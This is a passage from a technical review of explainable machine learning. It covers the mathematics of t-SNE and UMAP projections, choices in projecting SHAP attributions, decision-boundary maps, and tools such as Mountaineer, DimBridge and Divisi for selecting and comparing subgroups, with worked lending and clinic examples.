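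Suppose there are only three other applicants, at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and $\sigma_i=1$. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which sum to 0.753. Dividing each by the total gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The furthest applicant is three times as far away as the nearest, but its affinity is about a fiftieth as large.

The user doesn't set $\sigma_i$ directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, which is a smooth count of the neighbours that matter, and the software searches for the $\sigma_i$ that produces it:

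$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

In the example the perplexity is 1.7. If the user had asked for 2.8, the software would have widened $\sigma_i$ to about 2, and the affinities would have been 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The software searches for $\sigma_i$ separately for every case, so $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded parts of the table and large in sparse ones. The method then combines the affinities in both directions, with $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, so that even an outlier has some influence on the plot.

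On the plot, the affinity between two points comes from a Student-t distribution instead of a bell curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The reason is lack of space. Eleven points can all be the same distance from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat plot. If the plot shows small distances accurately, it has no room for all the moderately distant cases. The Student-t curve falls more slowly than a bell curve, so those cases can be much further out. Before normalisation, an affinity of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 0.8 on the bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$ and 1 on the Student-t curve, while an affinity of 0.01 corresponds to distances of 2.1 and about 10.

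Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Points that are too far apart on the plot attract each other, and points that are too close repel each other. The penalty is larger for separating true neighbours than for placing distant points close together. A pair with $p=0.10$ and $q=0.01$ adds 0.23 to the sum. With the values swapped, the term is slightly negative, and the only penalty is that the other pairs have less affinity to share. This is why t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances.

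The affinities also ignore some information about distance. Adding 100 to each squared distance in the example, giving 101, 104 and 109, leaves all three affinities unchanged, although the applicants are now almost equally far away. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a plot can't show how strongly its clusters are separated in the original data.

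### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, use a network of nearest neighbours. For each case, UMAP finds the $k$ closest others and gives each link a weight:

$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max\left(0,\;d(r_i,r_j)-\rho_i\right)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the software sets $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. For the applicant in the t-SNE example, the three distances are 1, 2 and 3. With $k=3$ the weights must add up to 1.58, which gives weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

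UMAP always gives a point's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. It combines the two directions of a link with $w_{ij}=w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}w_{j\to i}$, which equals 1 if either weight is 1. An applicant who is unlike all the others therefore still has a full-strength link to the nearest one.

The similarity of two points on the plot is $s_{ij}=(1+\alpha\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2\beta})^{-1}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. UMAP then reduces the cross-entropy between the network and the plot:

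$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{s_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-s_{ij}}\right]$$

The first part of the formula pulls linked cases together, and the second pushes unlinked cases apart. To save time, the software applies the push only to a random sample of cases. Its running time grows roughly as $n^{1.14}$ with the number of cases, compared with $n^2$ for the original t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the original t-SNE impractical much beyond 10,000 cases.

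*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier benchmarks and user studies and concluded that both methods suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, while PCA is better for judging distances. McInnes and colleagues' suggestion that UMAP "arguably" preserves more large-scale structure than t-SNE has not held up well. Jeon, Park and colleagues also found that 44% of the visual analytics papers they reviewed gave no reason for their choice of method.

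An analyst can use both types of method, for example UMAP to find possible subgroups and PCA to judge how different they are.

### Data projections and attribution projections

Suppose the bank's model adds up a separate effect for each feature. A debt ratio above 0.40 counts heavily against an applicant, income above 80 thousand dollars earns no further credit, and all that matters about years in the job is whether there are at least five. Four applicants might then have these features and SHAP attributions:

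| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Debt ratio | Years in job | Attribution: income | Attribution: debt ratio | Attribution: years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 0.39 | 4 | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Q | 50 | 0.41 | 4 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| R | 90 | 0.10 | 6 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| S | 240 | 0.35 | 25 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

P and Q have almost identical finances, so they are neighbours in a data projection. P's attribution vector is 0.30 from Q's but only 0.13 from R's. R and S have very different finances but identical attributions, so they share a point in an attribution projection.

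A data projection shows which applicants are alike, and an attribution projection shows which predictions have similar explanations. Linking the two shows where these groupings differ. If the analyst brushes a tight group around P and Q in the data projection and it splits in the attribution projection, the model probably has a threshold or an interaction nearby. If a tight group in the attribution projection scatters across the data projection, different applicants have the same explanation.

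Comparing the two plots by eye would not work, because rotating or mirroring a t-SNE or UMAP plot doesn't change how well it fits the data. A point at the top left of one plot and the bottom right of the other may not have moved relative to the other points.

Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, compared projections of features and of SHAP vectors on simulated data. They generated 1,500 cases with ten features and three classes. Cases whose first two features had opposite signs mostly belonged to the third class, so two sign patterns led to it (plus then minus, or minus then plus). A UMAP plot of the features showed no meaningful clusters. Plots of the SHAP vectors from a boosted-tree model and a neural network each showed four clusters, with the third class split by sign pattern.

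This test favoured attributions. The features were independent random numbers, so the data had no clusters for a projection to show, and both models were at least 94% accurate.

The clearest real example comes from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which used a model to predict kidney failure within four years from 333 features of 10,745 clinic visits by patients with chronic kidney disease. PCA of the SHAP values separated two kinds of risk factor, represented by blood creatinine and the urine protein-to-creatinine ratio. The researchers found PCA of the features themselves far less interpretable.

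A data projection can still show something useful that an attribution projection doesn't. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which a UMAP plot of patients' features split the cognitively normal patients into two groups. The groups matched the number of copies the patients had of a gene variant linked to the disease. In the 2026 follow-up, a neural network's attribution projection showed cognitively normal patients as one detached cluster.

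The type of model also affects the attribution projection. A single decision tree produces many small clusters, one for each leaf. On the Alzheimer's data, boosted trees produced many subgroups within each diagnosis, whereas the neural network produced a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. Both models were over 90% accurate, although the neural network used only patients with complete records. Clusters like these may come from how the model is built rather than from distinct types of patient.

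There is a less obvious problem with judging an attribution projection by how well it separates the classes. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so for any two cases

$$|f(x)-f(x')|=\Big|\sum_j(\phi_j-\phi'_j)\Big|\le\sum_j|\phi_j-\phi'_j|$$

Cases with similar SHAP vectors must have similar predictions, so a projection of these vectors will tend to separate approved from rejected applicants even if the model's decisions are mostly wrong. To see whether the model is right, the analyst should colour the points by whether the applicants repaid.

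### Raw or standardised attributions

Features need rescaling before a data projection, or income in dollars would dominate a debt ratio between 0 and 1. Lin and Fukuyama, for example, rescaled every feature in the Alzheimer's data to run from 0 to 1. SHAP values are already in the units of the model's output, so changes in a feature affect the grouping only if they affect the output, as *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) points out.

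Standardising the attributions, by dividing each column by its standard deviation, removes this advantage. Suppose the bank's model has 30 features, and the attributions have a standard deviation of 0.10 for three of them and 0.002 for the other 27. With raw attributions, the 27 minor features account for about 0.4% of the average squared distance between two applicants. After standardisation they account for 90%, so the plot mostly shows differences in features the model barely uses.

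Plain gradients are an exception because they depend on the units of each feature. The simplest fix is to multiply each gradient by the standard deviation of its feature. An analyst with a reason to emphasise a feature can also weight its column by hand, but the plot will then partly reflect the analyst's priorities.

With more than two classes, each feature has one SHAP value per class. Lin and Fukuyama placed these side by side, so the Alzheimer's data had 39 × 3 = 117 columns. An analyst interested in only one class could keep just that class's 39 columns.

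### Probability or log-odds

The same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.50 much further than one near 1. If a high debt ratio lowers the log-odds of a borderline applicant and a safe one equally, and their other log-odds attributions match, a projection of those attributions would place the two applicants close together, but a projection of probability attributions could place them far apart.

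For plain gradients in a two-class model, the gradient of the probability $p$ is exactly the gradient of the log-odds times $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.50$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Using probabilities therefore shrinks the attribution vectors of near-certain cases by a factor of about 25 compared with borderline ones, so differences between confidently approved applicants nearly vanish.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) recommends explaining log-odds to undo this compression. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so its method keeps probabilities a small margin away from both. Shrinking that margin from 0.001 to 0.00001 did not change the rankings of the input words. But it raises the largest possible log-odds from 6.9 to 11.5, so the distances between near-certain cases and the rest could change considerably, and a few near-certain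 cases could dominate a PCA.

The analyst can't simply convert SHAP values between log-odds and probability. SHAP averages over hidden features, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

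For models with many possible outputs, the scale can change which features rank highest. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared explanations of the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated word or word fragment. The three rankings of the prompt's contents correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.62.

Log-odds are usually better for seeing how a model combines evidence, because logistic regression and boosted trees add up contributions on that scale. Probability makes more sense when decisions depend on differences in probability, such as when a bank sets interest rates based on expected losses.

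### Signs and distance measures

Signed attributions are the safer default for comparing subgroups. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) explains that, by convention, an attribution's absolute value shows a feature's importance and its sign shows the direction. Projecting absolute values therefore groups applicants by which features mattered, regardless of direction. In the bank's two halves, years in the job would no longer distinguish anyone, because +0.3 and −0.3 both become 0.3. An applicant rejected for short employment could then land next to one approved for long employment.

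The distance measure determines which explanations count as similar. Euclidean distance, the usual default, compares the sizes of the attributions. Cosine distance compares only their proportions, so it treats (−0.30, −0.05, +0.10) and (−0.03, −0.005, +0.01) as identical, although the first is ten times as large. Ignoring size can help when measuring attributions in probabilities has shrunk some of the vectors. But it can mislead for applicants with near-average predictions, whose attributions may be so small that their proportions are mostly noise.

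Explanations can also be compared by how they rank the features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens to SHAP and LIME when numerical features such as age are grouped into ranges before training. The sizes of the SHAP values changed by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise, but the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. A Euclidean projection would therefore be more sensitive to this grouping than one based on ranks. But ranks give too much influence to tiny differences between unimportant features, much as standardisation does.

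Euclidean distances between attribution vectors don't depend on the SHAP baseline if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature. Changing the baseline then shifts every vector by the same amount, which is an advantage of using this distance. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a related result for a weighted naive Bayes classifier. The model's own log-odds contributions and its Shapley values differ only by a fixed shift, so both give exactly the same sums of absolute differences between cases.

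In the earlier example of gender coding, the man's and the woman's attributions are 10 apart under either coding, so changing the coding would change the bar chart but not the projection. The coding can change a projection that uses cosine distance, because cosine distance measures angles from zero. The coding can also change the projection when features interact.

### Neighbour counts and starting positions

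Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for perplexity and describe the results as fairly robust within that range. UMAP's neighbour count works in a similar way. Low values show fine detail but can turn noise into apparent structure. When McInnes and colleagues projected points spread at random through a cube, low neighbour counts produced patterns that were not in the data.

A high neighbour count can hide small subgroups. If a subgroup has 20 members and the neighbour count is 50, at least 31 of each member's neighbours must come from outside the subgroup. The links to these outside points may be weak, but they pull the subgroup towards the rest of the plot. An analyst interested in groups of about 20 should try a count below 20 as well as a larger one, and distrust a cluster that appears at only one setting. Min-dist matters less, since McInnes and colleagues regard it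 as essentially aesthetic.

Starting positions matter because t-SNE and UMAP both improve a layout step by step and can reach different results from different starts. The original t-SNE starts from random positions. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied the $p_{ij}$ by 4, which makes clusters tight enough to move past each other. UMAP normally starts from a layout computed from its network. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers, cites evidence that starting from a PCA plot gives more accurate results than starting at random. Starting from PCA also makes repeated runs more alike.

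### ShapDBM: decision maps from Shapley values

Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026), in *ShapDBM*, measured how the choice between data and attributions affects a decision boundary map, which colours every part of a plot by the class that the model would predict there. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the Shapley values of every case and project them, in the main experiments with t-SNE.
2. Train a neural network to go backwards, from a position on the plot to an input that the model can classify.
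3. Divide the plot into 500 × 500 pixels and generate an input for each pixel.
4. Colour the pixel by the model's prediction for that input.

For comparison, they made the same maps from projections of the original data. They used three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships (CIFAR-4). Map accuracy is the share of cases that fall on a pixel whose colour matches the model's prediction for that case.

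| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Map accuracy, data | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement on SVHN is large. The map made from the original images was so fragmented that it wrongly suggested the model confused the digits. Watkin and colleagues suspect that the data projection grouped these photographs by colour, which affects the model's output less than the shape of the digit does. On the other two datasets, map accuracy was five points lower with Shapley values, so the abstract's description of the quality as "similar or higher" is generous, although precision on CIFAR-4 rose from 0.51 to 0.63.

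The CIFAR-4 result also shows that a clear projection doesn't guarantee a good map. The Shapley projection separated the four classes better, but many aeroplanes still fell in areas coloured as ships. The inputs generated for the pixels barely resembled real photographs. Watkin and colleagues argue that such inputs help to explore the model's behaviour away from the data, but a prediction for an unrealistic image may be poor evidence of how the model treats real ones.

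Lin and Fukuyama's results on MNIST were less encouraging. Their neural network was 98% accurate, but a UMAP plot of its SHAP vectors merged six of the ten digits into one cluster. They attribute this to strokes whose position varies slightly between images, so the same shape produces attributions for different pixels. Watkin and colleagues found well-separated digits using a different projection method and many more images. Tabular data avoid the problem of shifting strokes because the income column means the same thing for every applicant. However, neither paper shows that Shapley values would improve a decision map of lending data.

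Brushing the SVHN map showed that the digits 3 and 7 each occupied several separate areas, which matched differences in brightness, such as light digits on dark backgrounds and the reverse. The team then filtered the images of 3s and 7s to keep only the edges and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, twice the gain in earlier work that filtered every digit. But choosing which images to filter requires knowing which digit each one shows. If the team filtered the test images the same way, the filter itself revealed that a digit was a 3 or a 7, information that a model in use would not have.

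Computing the Shapley values took 5 hours for CIFAR-4, 16 for MNIST and 21 for SVHN. Using a subset of 10,000 SVHN images cut the time to about 3 hours and still produced a usable map, with an accuracy of 86.2%, slightly higher than with the full dataset.

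## Selecting a subgroup by query, brush or automated search

An analyst can choose which cases to compare by writing a condition, drawing around points in the projection, or having software search for groups. The method affects which subgroups the analyst can find, and sometimes what a difference between their explanations means.

### Mountaineer's projection and query view

*MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that accepts both queries and brushes. It runs in a Jupyter notebook, a programming environment that many data scientists already use. The analyst supplies the dataset, the true classes, the model's predictions and the attributions from at least two explanation methods.

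Mountaineer's scatterplot projects the data rather than the attributions. The analyst can switch between t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and colour the points by true class or by whether the model's prediction was correct. A cluster of wrong predictions may point to a kind of case the model handles badly. A box beside the plot accepts SQL conditions on any column of the data, the predicted probability or the true class.

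Solunke and colleagues give the example of a medical practitioner who wants to see how the explanations perform for high-risk patients in a diabetes model, meaning those over 50 with high glucose. With 140 as an illustrative cut-off, the condition is `age > 50 AND glucose > 140`. Suppose it selects 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients. The views then respond as follows, and would do the same if the analyst had brushed those 200 points:

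| View | Response to the selection |
|---|---|
| Projection | Highlights the 200 patients |
| Two Mapper graphs, one per explanation method | Recolour each node by the density of selected patients in it |
| Data table | Lists the 200 patients, with their averages and the differences from the overall averages |
| Distributions | Draw the selection's curve over everyone's curve for each feature, and put the features that differ most first |
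| Attribution bars | Show each feature's mean importance in the selection under both methods, with the largest first |
| Distance matrix | Stays the same, because it compares the explanation methods over the whole dataset |

Each node of a Mapper graph is a cluster of patients with similar predicted probabilities and attributions. An analyst can also start from the graph, brushing a node to see where its patients fall in the projection. This is how an analyst selects by explanation in Mountaineer. In the earlier lending example, R and S had very different finances but identical attributions. A brush on the data projection would probably miss one of them, but a node could contain both.

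Some of what appears after the query is true by construction. Age and glucose will probably head the list of distributions because the query selected on them, so the informative differences start further down. The data table also compares the selection with everyone, including the selection itself. If the selection is a share $s$ of the data, then

$$\text{mean}_{\text{selected}}-\text{mean}_{\text{all}}=(1-s)\,(\text{mean}_{\text{selected}}-\text{mean}_{\text{rest}})$$

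If the 200 selected patients have an average body mass index (BMI) of 33 and the average for all 1,000 patients is 30, the table shows a difference of 3, but the difference from the other 800 patients is 3.75. If half the patients were selected, the table would show only half the difference between selected and unselected patients.

The attribution bars are signed means, so opposite attributions can cancel out. Mountaineer also rescales each method's attributions so that the largest absolute value becomes 5. One patient with an extreme attribution can therefore shrink everyone else's bars. An analyst comparing the bars of two selections should check that both use the same scaling.

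### Conditions on the model's output

Suppose the practitioner now adds `AND predicted_probability > 0.7`. Unlike the first two conditions, this one selects patients by the quantity that the attributions explain. If the average prediction is 0.35, each remaining patient's SHAP values must add up to more than 0.35, so the bars will lean positive whatever the patients are like.

The filter can also create differences between subgroups that the model treats the same way. For example, a model might have an average prediction of 0.50. It adds 0.20 for people over 50 and subtracts 0.20 for younger people, and it adds 0.20 for a high BMI and subtracts 0.20 for a low one. The two age groups are the same size, and half of each has a high BMI.

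| Patients | Prediction | BMI attribution | Prediction above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50, high BMI | 0.90 | +0.20 | Yes |
| Over 50, low BMI | 0.50 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Younger, high BMI | 0.50 | +0.20 | Yes |
| Younger, low BMI | 0.10 | −0.20 | No |

Without a filter, the mean BMI attribution is 0 in both age groups. Among patients with predictions above 0.4, it is still 0 for the older group but +0.20 for the younger one, because only younger patients need a high BMI to pass the filter. An analyst who overlooks this could wrongly conclude that the model relies on BMI to flag younger patients in particular. Selecting by whether the prediction was correct can cause the same problem, since correctness depends on the prediction.

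A plot of BMI attributions against BMI would prevent the mistake here, because it would show the same two values in both age groups. It also helps to define the subgroup by its inputs and look at the explanations before adding the condition on the output.

There are still good reasons to filter on output. A bank that has to explain its rejections needs to see the explanations for rejected applicants. Filtering can also make comparisons of explanation quality fairer. Some quality measures give worse scores where the model's output changes sharply with its inputs, so comparing only patients with predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 removes part of the difference this causes between groups.

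Mountaineer builds its Mapper graphs along the predicted probability. Patients selected by a filter on that probability will therefore gather at one end of both graphs, whether or not the two explanation methods agree.

### What queries miss and brushes distort

A query always selects the same patients from the same data, and the clinic can apply it to next year's patients too. But somebody has to think of the condition first. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) quotes a specialist who was looking for disparities in medical records with thousands of diagnosis codes. The specialist's team chose the codes that earlier literature had already linked to disparities, which is unlikely to uncover new disparities. Trying every condition by hand isn't practical either, because 100 features with two values each give over 1.3 million conditions that combine up to three features.

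A brush can pick out a group that nobody has named, but it selects points by their positions on the plot, which may misrepresent the original data. *Distortion-aware Brushing for Reliable Cluster Analysis in Multidimensional Projections* (Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes false neighbours, close on the plot but not in the original data, from missing neighbours, close in the data but not on the plot. Suppose an analyst brushes 50 applicants, of whom 40 belong together and have a debt-ratio attribution of −0.30. If the other 10 are false neighbours with an attribution of 0, the mean for the selection is −0.24. Missing neighbours make a group look smaller than it is, and the analyst may treat the separated parts as different subgroups.

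Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues designed a brush that moves points to correct these errors. The user holds the brush still for 0.8 seconds, and the software picks a compact set of similar cases underneath it. It then measures how close every other case $p$ is to the set $C$ of brushed cases in the original data:

$$\text{closeness}(p,C)=\frac{\sum_{q\in N(p)\cap C}s(p,q)}{\sum_{q\in N(p)}s(p,q)}$$

Here $N(p)$ contains the nearest neighbours of $p$, and the similarity $s(p,q)$ is higher when $p$ and $q$ share more neighbours. If a case has four neighbours with similarities of 10, 6, 3 and 1, and only the first two are in the brush, its closeness is 16/20 = 0.8. Cases with a closeness of 1 move into the brushed area, and cases with a closeness of 0 move away from it. The rest form a ring around it, with higher-closeness cases nearer the middle. The software repeats the calculation as the user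 drags the brush over more points.

In two studies with 24 participants in total, people separated clusters more accurately with this brush than with three earlier ones. In the first study, participants saw images of handwritten digits and had to brush all the examples of one digit. The researchers chose digits that form well-separated clusters and drew each point as its image, so participants could see which points belonged together. All four brushes were tested with these advantages, which an analyst looking at loan applicants would not have.

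Moving points near the brush can create new distortions elsewhere on the plot. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, since users may keep adding cases that resemble the ones they already have. Their software can return every point to its original position while keeping the colours of the selection, so the user can check how scattered the group was there.

### DimBridge: from a brush to a condition

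Another approach is to treat the brush as a rough suggestion and look for a written condition that matches it. In DimBridge, a tool by Montambault, Appleby and colleagues (2024), the user brushes some points and gets a short list of features with a range for each. For the bank, the result might be 0 to 2 years in the job and a debt ratio of 0.4 to 0.8.

Conditions like this are hard to optimise directly because a case is either inside the ranges or outside them. DimBridge replaces this hard boundary with a smooth score:

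$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j |a_j(x_j-\mu_j)|^b}$$

The range for feature $j$ has midpoint $\mu_j$ and half-width $1/a_j$, and $b$ sets how sharply the score falls at the edges. With $b=7$ and the ranges above, an applicant with 1.5 years in the job and a debt ratio of 0.5 scores 0.98, while one with 3 years and a debt ratio of 0.6 scores 0.008.

The software then adjusts all the ranges at once to minimise

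$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Big[y_i\log f(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-f(x_i)\big)\Big]+\gamma\sum_j|a_j|$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for brushed cases and 0 for the others. (The published formula omits the minus sign at the front.) The first part rewards high scores for brushed cases and low scores for the rest. The second part pushes each $a_j$ towards zero, which widens the range. Once a range covers all the data, it no longer excludes anyone, and the feature drops out of the condition. Because $a_j$ depends on the feature's units, the features need a common scale, as they do for a data projection.

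A user can also compare two subgroups by brushing both regions and asking what distinguishes them. In a projection of generated animal images, DimBridge separated kittens from puppies by whiskers and ear size. For a curved shape, the user drags the brush along the curve, and the software fits a series of ranges and adds a penalty for abrupt changes between consecutive ranges.

The fitted condition rarely matches the brush exactly. DimBridge colours cases purple if they are in the brush and satisfy the condition, blue if they are only in the brush, and red if they only satisfy the condition. Blue points may be false neighbours, and red points may be missing neighbours. Either can also mean that the condition describes a real group poorly.

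Suppose the analyst brushes 60 applicants and the condition selects 70, with 48 in common. The condition recovers 80% of the brushed applicants, and 69% of the applicants it selects were in the brush. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, is 2 × 48 / (60 + 70) = 0.74. DimBridge has a second algorithm that builds conditions piece by piece as long as this score improves, but it is too slow for interactive use. The faster method typically took less than 3 seconds on a graphics processor for datasets of up to 22,000 cases and 2,703 features.

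With an overlap like this, the analyst has two candidate subgroups. The one defined by the written condition is easier to repeat, but a difference in explanations that appears for only one of the two is suspect.

In one demonstration with diabetes data, the user brushes the lower left of the projection, gets ranges for several features, and drags the ends of the glucose range to medically meaningful values. The result is a query much like the one in Mountaineer, except that the brush suggested which features to include.

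The evidence for DimBridge consists mostly of such demonstrations and a case study with a graduate student in materials science, who explored about 500 theoretical models of an alloy. She found, for instance, that each small worm-shaped cluster contained a single temperature. The study shows that an expert could use the tool productively, but it doesn't measure how often the conditions are right.

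Montambault and colleagues acknowledge other limits in the method itself. It needs numerical features, so the analyst has to encode categories such as occupation as numbers. It returns only one condition, even if several fit about equally well. It also returns the best available match when the brushed pattern is an artefact of the projection, and only the colours show that the match is poor. Because each feature gets its own range, the condition can't describe a group such as applicants whose debt is high relative to their income, unless that ratio is already a column.

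*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) handles categories more naturally. It describes each cluster with rules that combine numerical ranges and categories, including negations such as "not self-employed". Its evaluation covered 98 clustering results and included a user study. *InfoClus* (2025) divides a projection into parts automatically, without a brush, and picks the features that best explain each part, weighing how much the user learns against the result's complexity. Because it starts from positions on the plot, it can be affected by the same distortions as a brush.

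### Divisi: searching for rules

Divisi, a tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, searches the data directly for conditions that define subgroups. The user chooses an outcome, such as a model error, and Divisi looks for subgroups in which that outcome is unusually common. All features have to be categorical, so the user first divides numerical ones into ranges.

Divisi avoids testing millions of combinations by drawing a random sample of cases, 100 by default, and considering only rules that at least one of them satisfies. Suppose one sampled applicant has less than 2 years in the job, a debt ratio above 0.4 and a mid-range income. Divisi scores each of these conditions alone, keeps the best 50, adds another of the applicant's characteristics to each, and scores the new combinations. By default it stops at three conditions and drops groups smaller than 1% of the data.

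The chance that a sample of $n$ cases includes someone from a group with share $s$ of the data is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

A random sample of 100 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The size of the dataset doesn't matter. Sampling only from cases with the outcome of interest raises the chance of including the groups the user is looking for, where that outcome is more common. If 11.5% of all predictions are wrong but 25% are wrong in the 1% group, a sample of 100 errors has an 89% chance of including at least one of its members.

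Divisi can sample a case from a group and still miss the group's rule. If two conditions matter a lot together but look unremarkable separately, Divisi could discard both before combining them. This is unlikely with 12 features, because each sampled case then has only 12 single conditions and Divisi keeps them all, but with 2,000 features it discards most of them.

The user can rank the results by several criteria at once, including the outcome's rate in the group, the share of all such outcomes that the group covers, the group's size and the simplicity of its rule. Another criterion divides the group's rate by the highest rate among simpler versions of its rule. If two conditions together give an error rate of 40%, and the better one alone gives 30%, the ratio is 1.33, so both conditions contribute to the higher rate.

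For a model that predicts from census data whether people earn at least $50,000, the first result was married people with no capital gains or losses. This group made up 38% of the data and had an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 11.6% overall, so it contained about 83% of all the errors.

Sivaraman and colleagues used Divisi to look for model errors, dissatisfied airline passengers and prompts that led language models to give unsafe answers. The same search should work for explanation quality. The bank could use disagreement between LIME and its model as the outcome, and Divisi would list the kinds of applicant for whom the two disagree most often. For a numerical column, such as instability or a single feature's attribution, Divisi can rank groups by how far their mean is from the overall mean.

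Divisi also has a t-SNE map on which the user can lasso an area and search for rules that describe it. This serves much the same purpose as DimBridge, but Divisi's rules use ranges the user set in advance, whereas DimBridge fits its own.

In a comparison with exhaustive search on three datasets, Divisi recovered more of the top 50 groups as the sample and the minimum group size increased. It was about as fast as exhaustive search on datasets with 12 and 22 features, but up to about 100 times faster on a set of reviews with 2,000 features. In a separate study, 13 data scientists used Divisi for about an hour each. Four had expected flight delays to matter for passenger satisfaction and were surprised that delays rarely appeared in the results. The study had no comparison tool, so it is unclear whether the participants would have learned as much by writing their own queries.

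The ranges can strongly affect the results. In the lending model from the previous section, a debt ratio above 0.40 counts heavily against an applicant. If the analyst selects a range from 0.30 to 0.50, the group mixes applicants from both sides of that threshold and may look ordinary. Overlap is another problem, since a rule that selects married people and a rule that selects husbands return many of the same people.

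Searching so many rules will also turn up some groups that stand out only by chance. Divisi reduces this problem by searching one part of the data and computing the displayed figures from another. But when the user re-ranks the groups, the ranking uses that second part, so a group can still reach the top of the list by chance.

### Recording a selection

Another analyst should be able to recover the same subgroup. What that takes depends on how the first analyst made the selection:

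| Selection | What to record |
|---|---|
| Any | Version of the dataset, identifiers and number of the selected cases |
| Query | Full text of the condition, units, treatment of missing values |
| Condition on model output | Model version, predicted class, probability or log-odds |
| Brush | Projected columns and their scaling, method, settings, random seed, software version, coordinates, outline of the brush |
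| DimBridge | The brush, the returned condition, any edits, the overlap between brush and condition |
| Divisi | Ranges for numerical features, random seed, search settings, outcome, ranking weights, split of the data |

The identifiers matter most for a brush, because a new run of t-SNE or UMAP can move the points so that the old outline encloses different people. But identifiers can't be applied to new patients, so a written condition, even an approximate one, is worth storing alongside the identifiers.

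Missing values can change a query's results without warning. In SQL, a patient with no glucose reading satisfies neither `glucose > 140` nor `NOT (glucose > 140)`, so a comparison of the two groups leaves that patient out. If the clinic stores missing readings as 0, the patient is instead counted as having low glucose.

A subgroup defined by the model's output may change when the model is retrained. The query `predicted_probability > 0.7` may then select different patients, so a change in the average attributions could come from the new membership, the new model or both. If the analyst has kept the old patient identifiers, they can recompute the attributions for the same patients and separate the two effects.

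The analyst should also record the selections that showed no notable difference. A difference found in the first subgroup tried is stronger evidence than the same difference found in the fortieth, but the saved query looks identical in both cases. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues leave a history of selections to future work, so an analyst using a tool like theirs would have to keep this log by hand.

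## Comparing explanation methods within the selected subgroup

The selected subgroup's attributions still depend on the explanation method. For the same 200 applicants, one method might rank debt ratio first and another income. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, that study covered six methods and four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

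Two explanation methods may give attributions in different units, so subtracting one set from the other doesn't measure how much the methods disagree. Mountaineer, the notebook tool whose query filter and linked views respond to a selection, compares the shapes of the two sets of attributions as well as their sizes.

### Mapper graphs of attributions

The idea comes from Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Representations of Local Explanations*, who call their method GALE. It builds one Mapper graph for each explanation method:

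1. Order the cases by the model's predicted probability. This quantity is called the lens.
2. Divide its range into overlapping intervals. With six intervals and a 40% overlap, each is 0.25 wide: 0 to 0.25, 0.15 to 0.40, 0.30 to 0.55, and so on up to 1.
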